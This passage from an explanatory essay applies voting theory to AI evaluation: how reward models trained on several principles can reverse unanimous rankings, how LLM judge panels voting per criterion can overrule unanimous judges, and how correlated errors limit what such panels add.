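| Answer B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.01 |

The reward model also multiplies the two features by weights, but the squares of its weights must add up to 1. Answer A scores far higher than the other two on feature 1, so training puts nearly all the weight there to get those two comparisons right by a wide margin. Answers B and C hardly differ, so ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the training loss. The reward model therefore scores B above C, although the only principle ranks C above B. With several principles, training can produce the same kind of error even with no explicit limit on the weights, because disagreement between the principles penalises large differences in reward, which has a similar effect.

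Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward model is made more flexible, whether as a polynomial of any fixed degree or as a simple neural network of any fixed width. Changing the training data works better. If the comparisons cover every kind of difference between answers evenly, and all the differences are the same size, a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features never reverses a unanimous ranking. It can still go against a majority of the principles. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault, since a rule that always followed the majority would switch completely from one set of principles to another when support moved from 49 to 51 per cent.

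These proofs show that training can go wrong, but not how often it does. In the workers' case, the complaint about premise voting was that votes on the reasons overruled a verdict everyone shared. The proofs describe the reverse problem, in which the trained verdict overrules reasons that all point the same way.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers now use language models to grade other models' answers, often in panels. Some panels vote on a final grade, while others vote on each criterion in a rubric. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026), from the company PortexAI, describes a framework of the second type. Each criterion passes if more than half of the judges accept it, and the answer passes if the points for those criteria add up to at least a set threshold.

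This is premise voting with weights, and voting theory predicts that it can overrule a unanimous panel. Suppose five criteria are worth 20 points each and the pass mark is 60:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Criterion 5 | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | no | no | no | 40 | fail |
| Judge 2 | yes | yes | no | no | no | 40 | fail |
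| Judge 3 | yes | no | yes | no | no | 40 | fail |
| Judge 4 | no | yes | yes | no | no | 40 | fail |
| Judge 5 | no | no | yes | yes | no | 40 | fail |
| Majority | yes (3–2) | yes (3–2) | yes (3–2) | no (4–1) | no (5–0) | 60 | pass |

The panel passes an answer that all five judges would fail. Nehring's theorem implies that changing the share of votes each criterion needs could not always prevent this.

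The panel could avoid this result by awarding points in proportion to the votes. The first three criteria would then earn 12 points each and the fourth would earn 4, for a total of 40, which is also the average of the judges' own scores. The conflict therefore arises because a majority vote counts three votes out of five the same as five, not because of the weights. But averaging does not help with strict requirements. Suppose an answer must fail if it is either dangerous or defamatory. If two judges think it is dangerous and two others think it is defamatory, four of the five would fail it, yet the panel rejects each charge by three votes to two.

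Looram and colleagues compared a panel of five large models with a panel of five small ones on the same answers. The two panels agreed on individual criteria about 84 per cent of the time on average, while their overall scores often stayed similar. This suggests that a panel's reasons may be less dependable than its verdict, which matters if a developer wants to use those reasons to correct a model. Looram and colleagues did not test criterion voting against verdict voting.

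The exact scoring formula may matter less than the criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judgments on them fixed and varied only the formula that combined those judgments into a single score. Neither different weights nor a hierarchy of criteria gave consistent improvements. But all of these formulas start from the same judgments on the criteria, so we can't infer from this result whether a panel should vote on criteria or verdicts.

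### How much a panel adds

The accuracy argument for premise voting relies on the jury model, which assumes that voters make independent mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this assumption on nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets, deciding, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer.

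If n judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, their votes carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)φ) independent votes. On the first dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise this above about 2.6. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48.

| | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
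|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Second dataset | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Third dataset | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items in the first dataset, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9 per cent of the time. The "correct" answers are the majority opinions of people, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But Kohli found nearly the same correlation between the judges' errors on a set of questions with fixed answers.

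Kohli did not study votes on premises, but the jury model gives a rough idea of what the finding means for them. Suppose that an answer must meet two criteria, each as likely to hold as not, and that judges are right about each criterion 68 per cent of the time, the average accuracy of the judges on the first dataset. If their errors are independent, the chances of a correct verdict are:

| Independent judges | Voting on each criterion | Voting on the verdict |
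|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 79% | 79% |
| 9 | 88% | 84% |

Nine independent judges should vote on the criteria. But a panel equivalent to about two independent judges falls between the first two rows, where the methods are equally accurate. So a developer who adds models to a panel to benefit from criterion voting may gain very little. This inference assumes that each judge's errors on the two criteria are independent. If those errors are correlated, the difference in accuracy between the methods is even smaller.

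Kohli tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer the newest, but later models also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three cheaper language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", which return only a probability for each possible grade. The language models repeated 96 per cent of one decision model's most confident mistakes and 86.5 per cent of the other's. If the errors had been independent, about half would have matched. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated these mistakes.

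Rao and Callison-Burch also had the language models judge one criterion at a time and then the whole rubric at once, and the study's conclusions held in both modes. The judges gave a separate verdict on every criterion in both modes, so this comparison doesn't test premise voting against verdict voting either.

Repeated votes by one model add even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model chose the better of two answers 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote, 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five. A panel can also outvote the one judge that notices a problem. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined fact-checking cases in which the evidence conflicts and the right response is to report the conflict. Single judges gave a one-sided ruling in 84 per cent of these cases and panels of three in 89 per cent, though a second dataset showed no such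 difference. In a version with an explicit option for conflicting evidence, the panel still gave 27 one-sided rulings, and in 13 of them it had outvoted a judge that did not take a side.

Other results are more favourable to panels. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), panels of three or four models from different families were better at picking correct answers than trained reward models, but they could not correct misconceptions that all their members shared and did not beat a much stronger single member. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Majority Voting* that methods that account for how judges' errors are related can also improve on majority voting. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give an example in which a method that assumes independence assigns almost all the probability to the wrong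 answer, even when given each judge's exact accuracy. Their alternative did better on three real datasets.

Kohli is more pessimistic. Standard ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A method based on the correlations closed about 21 per cent on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. Both findings can be true, because modelling the dependence stops a panel from counting the same mistake several times but does not add information that none of the judges has.

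In Kohli's study, asking the judges to reason before they voted raised the correlation between their errors from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 69.2 per cent. This suggests that models may not become more independent when they spell out their reasons, although the judges in this study still voted only on the final answer.

No published study appears to have directly compared voting on premises with voting on verdicts among AI models. The closest is probably *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which merges similar lines of reasoning, so that repeating an argument gives it no extra weight, and then checks the points where the remaining lines diverge. This method examines the models' reasons instead of counting votes on them.

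A direct test would not need new models or judges, because panels like those in Looram and colleagues' study already record each judge's vote on every criterion. A researcher could work out the verdict that each judge's votes imply, take a majority of those verdicts, and compare it with the panel's result on answers whose quality is known. The same records would show how often the two methods disagree.
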